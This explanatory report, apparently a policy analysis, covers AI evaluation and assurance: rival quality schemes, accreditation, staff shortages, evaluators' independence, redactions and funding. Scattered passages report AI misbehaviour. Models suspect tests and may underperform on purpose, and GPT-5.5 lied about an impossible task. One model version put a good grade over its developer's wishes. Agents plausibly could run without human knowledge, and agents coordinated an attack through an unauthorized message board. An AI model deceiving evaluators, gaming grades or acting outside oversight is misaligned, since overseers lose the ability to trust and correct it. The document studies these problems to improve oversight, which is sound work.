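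By late 2026 the consortium had a chair, a division of labor and a program for its first year, which was about half over. Professional certification was to come only after the first three tasks. A British client hiring an AI auditor still had to judge the auditor's experience for itself.

### Rival definitions of quality

Other groups are defining levels of assurance before a profession has formed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, in a framework Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors. A higher level requires more access and a broader examination, and gives readers more confidence in the conclusion. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a range from limited to very high assurance.

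The levels are useful because "audited" can describe very different degrees of scrutiny. One developer might let an auditor question a finished model for a week, while another might open its internal records and let the auditor interview staff. Both could advertise an outside audit, but customers could see from the stated levels that the two reports deserve different amounts of trust.

Brundage told Lawfare that the top level is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty, where countries that distrust each other would need to catch deliberate cheating. He also described the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a safer model than the one it uses.

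AVERI mainly develops standards, but in summer 2026 it tried a way to make tests harder to game. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without showing Google the questions or receiving the model's code and weights. Both sides approved the software in advance, and the test ran in a sealed computing environment that neither could look into. Only AVERI could read and grade the answers.

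The method added less than 5% to the computing cost, by one estimate, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the pilot is evidence that the method can work but doesn't show that the model is safe.

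The AI Evaluator Forum focuses on evaluators and the terms they work under. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to use several organizations with deep expertise in different risks. It calls for evaluators to control what their reports say, explain their methods and access, and disclose any disagreements with each other or with the developer's staff. The letter also sets conditions on evaluators' financial ties.

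Publishing evaluators' disagreements could help readers more than a certificate would. If two competent teams study the same model and reach opposite conclusions, the question is probably unsettled, and readers would not have learned that from a single approved auditor. But the letter leaves open who decides whether an evaluator has enough expertise. In practice the developer decides, because it grants access to the model.

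OpenAI's guidance is about whether a test result supports the evaluator's conclusion. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of conclusion. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should give it the strongest tools and largest budget a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the best attack a realistic opponent could make. A setup that suits a fair comparison may badly underestimate what either model can do.

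The guidance also lists five kinds of distortion for evaluators to look for: shortcuts, refusals, questions the model has already seen, broken questions, and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why deliberate underperformance is hard to test for. Apollo told the model, in effect, that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those trials, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its conduct, compared with none of the comparison trials. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the threat was real.

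This is the most detailed of these attempts to say what makes a test valid, but it comes from OpenAI, which sells models that evaluators test. Most of the advice tells evaluators to try harder to bring out dangerous abilities, which would make results more alarming, so OpenAI does not appear to be seeking lenient tests. The advice openly leaves out how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Nobody outside OpenAI has the job of checking whether evaluators follow it.

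The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, wrote two standards that cover a company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organization controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems, including the competence of their staff.

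A company can therefore hold a 42001 certificate and still sell a poor model. For instance, an auditor might confirm that a lender has named someone responsible for bias, tests its software every six months and records the results. The auditor need not repeat the tests. The certificate is useful evidence that the lender is organized to find problems, but a customer could easily mistake it for a judgement of the software.

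Insurers have a more direct interest in quality, because they lose money when an audit misses a serious fault. Suppose an insurer covers a company for $1 million. If a careful audit lowers the yearly chance of a full claim from 4% to 2%, it saves the insurer an average of $20,000 a year. The insurer could offer most of that as a discount, which would give the company a reason to pay more for a careful audit.

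techUK says that insurers already consider assurance when they decide what to cover, but it gives no figures. The most developed example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from AIUC, a company that combines certification with insurance. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a long-established examination of a company's security and related controls. The offer includes technical tests of AI agents every three months.

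Insurance will work better for common, moderate losses than for disasters. An insurer that covers thousands of customer service agents can use claims data to learn which audits predict losses. It has no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks and would probably exclude or cap such losses. An audit that satisfies an insurer may therefore provide little information about the risks that matter most in frontier evaluation.

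| Scheme | Written by | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Brundage and colleagues | How much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support |
| Minimum conditions for embedding | AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators' independence, expertise and openness |
| Evaluation guidance | OpenAI | Whether a test result supports the conclusion |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Joint ISO and IEC committee | An organization's procedures for managing AI |
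| ISO/IEC 42006 | Joint ISO and IEC committee | Bodies that certify organizations against 42001 |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | The safety and security of AI agents |

An audit could do well under one of these schemes and badly under another. An accredited certification body might follow ISO/IEC 42006 fully and still not know how to test a model for scheming, while a small research group might run an excellent test with none of the quality procedures an accreditor expects.

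### Should assessors need accreditation now?

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the promised assessments. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that agrees to examine only a few safeguards, and customers might then read the firm's favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

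Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, clear statements of what an assessor did not examine, independent review of assessors' work, and accreditation where appropriate. Desai also argues that assessments need two kinds of expertise, since people who understand dangerous model behavior may know little about auditing a company's controls, and vice versa.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so a rule requiring accreditation would help it and exclude some of its competitors. But the experience in New York supports much of the article's argument. Employers there bought reports from suppliers whose competence nobody had checked, and the reports varied widely in depth despite having the same legal name.

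The best objection to accreditation is that accreditors would have to decide what counts as competent work before the experts have. The UK government gave this reason for not starting with firms or processes. Krywko similarly reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Recent results show that evaluation methods are still unsettled. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Results can also depend on which version of a model evaluators test. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo compared versions of an OpenAI model from different points in training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version chose whatever would earn a good grade over its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.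 If accreditors in 2025 had required a test of only the final model, they might have officially approved a method that many specialists soon considered inadequate.

Much of this uncertainty concerns frontier evaluation, so it weakens the case for accreditation less in the general market. People know how to calculate an impact ratio, and an accreditor could reasonably require auditors to use real data, explain their sample and keep records that others can check. Even in frontier evaluation, rules about confidentiality, record-keeping and stating the limits of a test don't depend on which test is best. Regulators could set these rules soon and leave the choice of tests open for longer.

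Accreditation would still need to require little paperwork. A large assessment firm already has quality manuals and compliance staff, while METR or SecureBio would have to take scarce experts away from testing to write the manuals and handle compliance. If accreditation mostly measured administration, it could push out some of the people best able to find a dangerous ability.

### The shortage of qualified staff

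Higher standards will be hard to meet because few people can do the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or those about how AI companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuing audits "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

No official count of frontier evaluators exists. If ten developers had to meet both the Illinois and the Massachusetts requirements, they might need about 75 people working all year. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people between them. Many of the field's other experts already work for developers or government institutes, and developers can usually pay more than nonprofits.

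Seventy-five people is a small number for a large consultancy, but they can't all be general auditors. An evaluation of biological risk needs someone who knows which laboratory steps are hard and someone who can get the best performance out of a model, and adding accountants would not replace either of them.

General AI assurance employs far more people, yet British suppliers, especially smaller ones, also report staff shortages. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, the client's industry and a system's effects on the public, and few people have studied all of these.

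Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Suppliers mostly train auditors themselves, because existing courses are expensive and often not practical enough. A small company might spend a year training someone and then lose them to a larger competitor. A recognized qualification would make hiring easier, but it would also help competitors poach trained staff.

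The shortage makes the timing of any licensing rule important. A state that licensed only people with several years of frontier evaluation experience might approve too few to do the audits it required. If it licensed anyone with a background in auditing, companies could meet the deadline with reports that missed the main technical risks. Licensing whole teams would be more practical. An experienced auditor could run the process while a biologist and a machine learning specialist did the testing, and newer staff could learn from all three.

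## Can an evaluator paid by the company it examines be independent?

An evaluator can charge a developer and still publish unfavorable results. Apollo Research generally charges for its work, and it reported that GPT-5.5 lied about an impossible programming task in 29% of trials. But research in other industries shows that auditors tend to favor the companies that choose and pay them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in AI. Refusing fees would not fully solve the problem, because developers also control access to their models and much of what evaluators can publish, and evaluators often know the people they assess.

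### How a finding can bend without a lie

Evaluators make many judgement calls, and honest evaluators can reach quite different results. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half when reviewers threw out successes that relied on shortcuts. An evaluator who prefers one answer can reach it without inventing data, by checking only until the result looks right.

Fees influence an evaluator most when the client might hire it again. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the firm $1 million in expected revenue. This incentive can affect the work even if nobody calculates it. A manager worried about losing the account might ask for a second check of every alarming result but accept reassuring ones without one. Over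 many projects, the uncorrected mistakes would mostly favor the client.

An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. To avoid a dispute, it might ask for a summary of the training records when it needs the full records. It could then truthfully report that it found no misconduct in the material it examined. It might also drift toward research questions that developers like, because those are the ones it can get data for.

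A developer that controls publication can distort a report even when it redacts in good faith. If evaluators have ten pieces of evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer removes the seven strongest because they contain trade secrets, every remaining sentence is true but the case looks much weaker than it is. Evaluators who expect this may leave some points out of the draft.

Social and career ties have most influence when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an evaluator might find a log in which an AI agent deleted a file it had no reason to touch. The agent may have been hiding something, or the software may have had a bug. An evaluator with no ties to the developer would probably record both possibilities, but a friend of an engineer who worked on the agent might accept the engineer's word that it was a bug. Someone who hopes to work for the developer has a similar reason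 to accept that explanation. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier developers, which gives them a financial stake as well.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that requires many polluting factories to get an outside environmental audit every year. Factories traditionally chose their own auditors and paid them directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator for two years to test a different system. Their sample had 473 factories, and about half of them kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

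- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were inventing passing results that looked realistic.

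Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Factories then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings varied across factories), with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest factories. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. So the old system's false reports came largely from its incentives, and reporting could improve without replacing dishonest auditors.

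The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The repeat checks may have caused much of the effect, since an auditor who knows an engineer might visit next week has a good reason to take a real reading. Changing only who pays might have achieved much less.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face the same basic incentive, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can reward a lenient one with more work. From 2028, Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did. Its law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' checks.

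Repeat checks would be harder in AI. A second engineer measuring the same chimney can expect a similar number, but two careful teams testing the same model could get very different results, for instance because they disagree about whether to count cheating as success. That choice made an enormous difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A repeat check could still catch invented data, careless scoring or a test that the evaluator never ran, as long as the developer kept the exact version of the model. It would be much less useful for judging whether an evaluator had interpreted ambiguous evidence too favorably.

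Random assignment would help even if only three organizations could test a model for biological risks, because none of them could win extra work by being lenient. But with so few evaluators, a developer could in effect choose its own by objecting to the other two, for example to one because of a past dispute and to the other because it works for a competitor.

Gujarat's regulator also had the legal power to inspect factories, order them to close and have their electricity and water cut off, so a truthful report could have consequences. Frontier developers mostly grant evaluators access voluntarily, and the Belfer Center found no documented response to 86% of the significant findings it studied. Making evaluations more honest might therefore improve safety less than making pollution audits more honest reduced emissions.

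Credit ratings are closer to frontier evaluation in that a rating is an expert's judgement about a future risk. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied American corporate bonds from the 1970s in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Early in the decade, bond issuers paid Moody's for ratings, while Standard & Poor's charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality.

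Who paid these large firms seems to have affected their ratings, even though their business depended almost entirely on their reputation for good judgement. A well-known name such as Accenture is therefore only partial protection against the same pressure. The comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate.

### What METR could not publish

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows how control over publication works in practice. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also judged that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

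Anthropic gave METR unusually good evidence. It shared data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and arranged interviews with staff. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It could share its main conclusions freely. It cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

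Readers can check some conclusions better than others. The public report includes data on the pace of progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on that point. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because without it, readers might have assumed the public report included all the evidence.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same, which could make AI development more dangerous. Publishing it would also reduce Anthropic's lead. Because secrecy served both the public interest and Anthropic's commercial interest, outsiders can't tell which was the reason for a particular redaction.

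METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this case. The terms Anthropic had described in October for its embedded METR team sound narrower. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as limiting redactions to categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The most likely explanation is timing, since METR had been working on the assessment for several months and may have agreed to its terms earlier. The next few reports should show whether less evidence is redacted under the narrower rules.

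Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had already argued for more openness in September. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that developers rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could verify. Readers can interpret a financial auditor's one-page opinion because accounting rules define what it means. AI evaluators' opinions have no such rules, so readers lose much more when the evidence is hidden.

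### Are evaluators too close to developers?

Some critics think the leading evaluators would lack independence even with full publication rights. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum and describes how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One evaluation group's chief executive, for example, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic funder. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

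Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test to the field. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of its staff's conflicts would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks many would. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, but he argues that the structure still makes it hard for the public to trust the results, whatever any individual intends.

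The connections are a fair reason for caution, but Bak-Coleman does not give an example of a finding they changed. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Investors in AI companies might want reassuring results, while many donors to AI safety groups give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and they may welcome alarming results. Readers can't assume these pressures cancel out.

Gyges makes a more specific case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center shared with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Gyges suspects, but cannot prove, that the money was always meant for METR.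 Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR responds to such concerns mainly by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy and promising to report any conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but the ties remain, and METR still decides for itself which conflicts matter. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR could easily afford this, and an outside review would be more convincing than a self-assessment.

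Gyges also objects that METR's staff know Anthropic can make them leave. METR's record is the best reply to this objection so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR published its original review alongside an updated one and told readers to rely on the original. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

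METR has kept disagreeing since then, and its conclusions show that it is willing to criticize its hosts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the participating companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running without human knowledge.

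Still, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in both reviews, so the record doesn't include the hardest case, in which an embedded evaluator publicly concludes that the developer should stop training its next model. Nobody knows how a developer would treat that evaluator. METR also takes no fees, so its record provides little evidence about evaluators that take them.

Daily contact with a company's staff could gradually weaken an evaluator's independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for Friday drinks with the staff, and find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

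Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Both of his points seem right, and together they mean that the contact an evaluator needs also threatens its independence. Rotating evaluators would help, but one who leaves after a year takes knowledge that a replacement could need months to learn. It might be better to keep some of the team outside the developer. Colleagues who had never met the developer's staff could review the embedded team's conclusions and ask why it had given the developer the benefit of the doubt.

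Chiodo and Edwards are also skeptical about redactions. Amodei has promised that Anthropic won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." A promise about motives is hard to verify when the developer decides what counts as confidential. The promise would be easier to enforce if an outside referee could read the full text and reject unnecessary redactions.

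### Evaluators that refuse fees and evaluators that charge

METR and AVERI both refuse cash from frontier developers, but METR also refuses donations that the developers' employees make or direct. Its policy was apparently less strict before. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on a forum, under the username elizabethbarnes, that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the level of senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

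MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from developers and their executives, and took no payment for its test of Google's model. The rule allows donations from developers' other employees, and The Decoder reported that some of the $7.5 million AVERI launched with came from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". These donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, but many probably also own shares in them.

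Both organizations accept free use of developers' models. Gyges regards this as another form of payment, because developers sell access to their models. The objection is strongest when the evaluator benefits beyond the test itself, and METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering. METR could afford to buy at least some of its tokens. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, so ten similar inquiries a year would cost $4 million.

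Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that clients should generally pay market rates until the field has a better arrangement. Apollo does not accept payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, or separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but Apollo still stands to gain from repeat business.

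Charging developers for evaluations has advantages. Donors can lose interest, and if legal mandates made the market ten times larger, donations might not cover it. It also seems odd for charities to pay for the safety checks of companies with billions of dollars in revenue. But it is difficult to get developers to pay without letting them choose the evaluator.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

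Anthropic doesn't defend direct payment as a lasting solution. Stanciuc reports that it would prefer pooled or government funding. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." A month later, it included financial and operational independence among its criteria for evaluators. Accenture can meet the financial criterion more easily than a specialist firm because it has a large income from other clients.

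Most of the proposed remedies deal with money, and few of them affect the other threats.

| Remedy | Fees | Access | Publication | Social and career ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing fees | Removes the threat, except for free model use | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pooled industry money | Helps if developers can't choose the evaluator | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Government funding | Helps if developers can't choose the evaluator | Helps only with a legal right of access | Helps only with a legal right to publish | No effect |
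| Assignment by a third body | Removes the reward for leniency | Helps if the developer can't refuse the evaluator | No effect | Helps if assignments rotate |
| Limits on other business | Reduces the amount at stake | No effect | No effect | Helps if they include waiting periods before changing jobs |

A pool would cost developers little. On the rough estimate used earlier, the audits and evaluations that Illinois and Massachusetts might require would cost about $30 million a year. That would be 0.03% of the combined revenue of ten developers that together take in $100 billion. But voluntary contributors could threaten to leave after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would protect evaluators better.

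Who picks the evaluator matters more than where the money comes from. If developers could choose any evaluator and have a shared fund pay, lenient evaluators would still win more work. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", which removes the reward for leniency even if the developer pays the evaluator directly. He is most confident that the field should adopt an explicit policy before it comes to depend on clients and accept weak standards, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

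*Outsider Oversight* (2022) also favors having a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or paying them from a central fund. It recommends an oversight board for AI auditors that could set the scope of audits, require rotation and discipline auditors who break the rules. But a developer often knows which evaluator best understands its systems, and random assignment could send a cybersecurity specialist to evaluate biological risks. The board could instead draw from a short list of organizations qualified for each type of risk.

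Government funding is an alternative to money from developers, and evaluators already receive some. METR's supporters, for example, include the UK AI Security Institute. But a government that sees its leading developer as a national asset may not welcome an alarming report, and a new administration can change priorities, as happened with CAISI's agreements. If several governments paid for separate evaluations, each would have less influence.

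Financial auditing rules commonly bar a firm that checks a company's accounts from selling it certain other services. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar restrictions in frontier AI, along with public registers of conflicts and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Under a 15% limit, a firm would need $16 million in annual revenue before it could accept $2.4 million for a six-person embedded team. Accenture would easily meet that requirement, but many specialist firms would not, even if they were better at the work.

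These limits also need to cover what an evaluator buys from the developer. A rule that restricted only what the evaluator sold would not cover Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code. If Accenture depends on Anthropic's products to serve its own clients, it has a reason, apart from any evaluation fees, to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Access and publication need their own rules. The Massachusetts proposal goes furthest, because it would give evaluators legal backing for access and publication, which METR lacks at Anthropic. But it would still let each developer choose its evaluator and, in most cases, pay it.

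## Does the market pay for research or for repeatable services?

Clients mostly pay for repeatable services, while donors and public grants fund much of the research behind them. A repeatable service follows a settled method, so a supplier can sell it to one client after another with little change. General AI assurance consists largely of such services. Frontier evaluation is more of a mix of research and repeatable services, because organizations often invent the tests they run for developers, and a test can go out of date within a year.

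### Telling research from service

Work counts as research here if it answers an open question, is published in enough detail for others to check, and produces a result other people can use. It counts as a repeatable service if the supplier applies a settled method for one client. Each piece of work is classified separately, so the same team can do both. For example, a team does research when it discovers how to tell when a model suspects it is being tested, and provides a service when it runs the same check on the next ten models for their developers.

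A service can be more useful than research. For example, a bank about to use a new model to approve loans needs a competent routine test more than it needs a paper. Many outputs also meet only some of the conditions, especially in frontier evaluation, where evaluators often publish their conclusions but withhold questions, transcripts or internal documents.

| Output | Open question | Others can check it | Others can use it | Who paid | Result |
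|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Donors, with free model use from developers | Research |
| METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report | Partly | Partly | A little | METR's donors | Mixed |
| SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Partly | Yes, under license | Grants at first, then license fees | Research that became a service |
| Apollo's study with OpenAI of models that suspect a test | Yes | Partly | Yes | A joint project | Research |
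| Apollo's regular tests of new models | Sometimes | Partly | A little | Mostly developers | Mostly service |
| Irregular's paper with RAND on protecting models from theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated by Irregular | Research |
| Irregular's simulated attacks for developers | Sometimes | Rarely | A little | Developers | Mostly service |
| A bias audit under New York City's law | No | Rarely | No | The employer or software vendor | Service |
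| A certificate for an AI management system | No | No | No | The certified company | Service |

METR's time horizon meets all three conditions. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. One task, speeding up trading software with custom code for graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, a single scale lets people compare very different models. GPT-2 could complete only two-second tasks, while GPT-5 could complete tasks of about three hours, 5,400 times as long.

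That increase amounts to between 12 and 13 doublings in the six and a half years between the two models, or about one every six months. METR's *Why donate?* gives a roughly similar doubling time of about seven months. Nobody had measured this pace before METR. It published its method and later a note on how much the results depend on its modelling assumptions, and forecasters now use the measurements.

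Each new measurement applies an existing method to one more model, so on its own it looks like a service. But the trend exists only because METR kept measuring new models and published the results. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and it took no payment for any of them. It wrote twelve in partnership with developers and three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download. If a supplier did the same work confidentially for 15 clients, the public would not see a trend.

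Donors also pay for work that looks much more like a service. In October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of the part of Anthropic's August report that dealt with models pursuing the wrong aims. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. The review is an expert reading of one company's document, much as a consultant might provide. Readers can follow the argument, but other evaluators can't do much with it beyond learning how to write a similar review.

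SecureBio's virology test began as research into whether models could solve practical laboratory problems as well as specialists. Now that the test exists, running it on a new model is mostly a service, and SecureBio can license the test to several developers. SecureBio restricts access to the questions, partly because they could spread dangerous knowledge, so outsiders cannot check every answer.

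Irregular's best-known research paper, written with RAND, is about preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Developers that have never hired Irregular can use the paper to plan their defenses. When Irregular simulates an attack for one developer, it may find an equally important weakness, but other developers benefit only if someone publishes the finding.

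Bias audits and management-system certificates are repeatable services. New York's auditors calculate a ratio that the city has defined, and a certification body compares a company's procedures with an existing standard. Either job can require difficult judgement without answering a general question. The British market for advice and software tools also includes a lot of repeatable work, although suppliers may do some research before building a new tool.

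### Where the evaluators' income comes from

No evaluator discussed here has published a full breakdown of its income into fees, grants, donations and investment. The evaluators' announcements and their funders' records give some of the amounts.

| Evaluator | Fees from companies | Government money | Donations | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None from AI companies | A small European contract and support from the UK AI Security Institute | About $17 million through one 2024 project; about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 | None |
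| SecureBio | Project fees and test licenses, amount unpublished | An American award and a share of a European contract | A multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving | None reported |
| Apollo Research | Evaluation fees, amount unpublished | A UK contract, amount unpublished | $1.5 million to start in 2023, and later support for research | A seed round, amount unpublished |
| Irregular | Most of its "millions" in annual revenue, probably | About £750,000 in UK contracts in 2024 | None reported | $80 million |

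METR is the easiest to classify because donations supply almost all its cash income. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its largest early funding, from a program that gathers donors around a few large projects. METR shared the money with RAND, which focused on the misuse of AI while METR focused on whether models can act autonomously. METR planned to develop new methods and help companies and governments run the tests, so even this donation paid for some service work. Many others have since supported METR, including The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

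These figures leave out free use of developers' models, which can be worth a lot. In 2026, thieves stole an API key from METR and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An unnamed developer had supplied the credits for free. A single key could therefore give METR access to more computing than many government contracts would buy.

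Apollo Research relied on donors while it developed its first methods. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Apollo was still looking for donations in December 2024, when it was 18 months old. When it became a company about a year later, it paid its former charity for the intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised its seed investment to build products.

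Irregular has the most private money, but most of it came from investors, mainly the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Irregular (2025) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers it works with. If "millions" in revenue meant $5 million a year, the $80 million from investors would equal 16 years of sales. Investors evidently expect the company to grow well beyond its present business, and they will probably favor products it can sell many times.

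*Funders*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, shows how much clearer these accounts could be. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, and gives the purpose of many. Donations in 2026 included $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for general support, $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 for computing. General support made up 87% of the $26.1 million listed for that year, which leaves Epoch AI free to choose most of its questions. A client buying a test would rarely give a supplier that much freedom.

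One weakness of this system is that Apollo, SecureBio and Epoch AI share an important funder, Coefficient Giving. If it changed its priorities, several organizations would need new money at once. Fees from developers would make them less dependent on one donor but more dependent on a few developers.

### METR's six-day investigation and the study it could not afford

Research can be expensive even when an evaluator has free access to the evidence. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research used about $400,000 of model credits in six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorized shared message board. In October 2026, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month study would cost more than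 $10 million.

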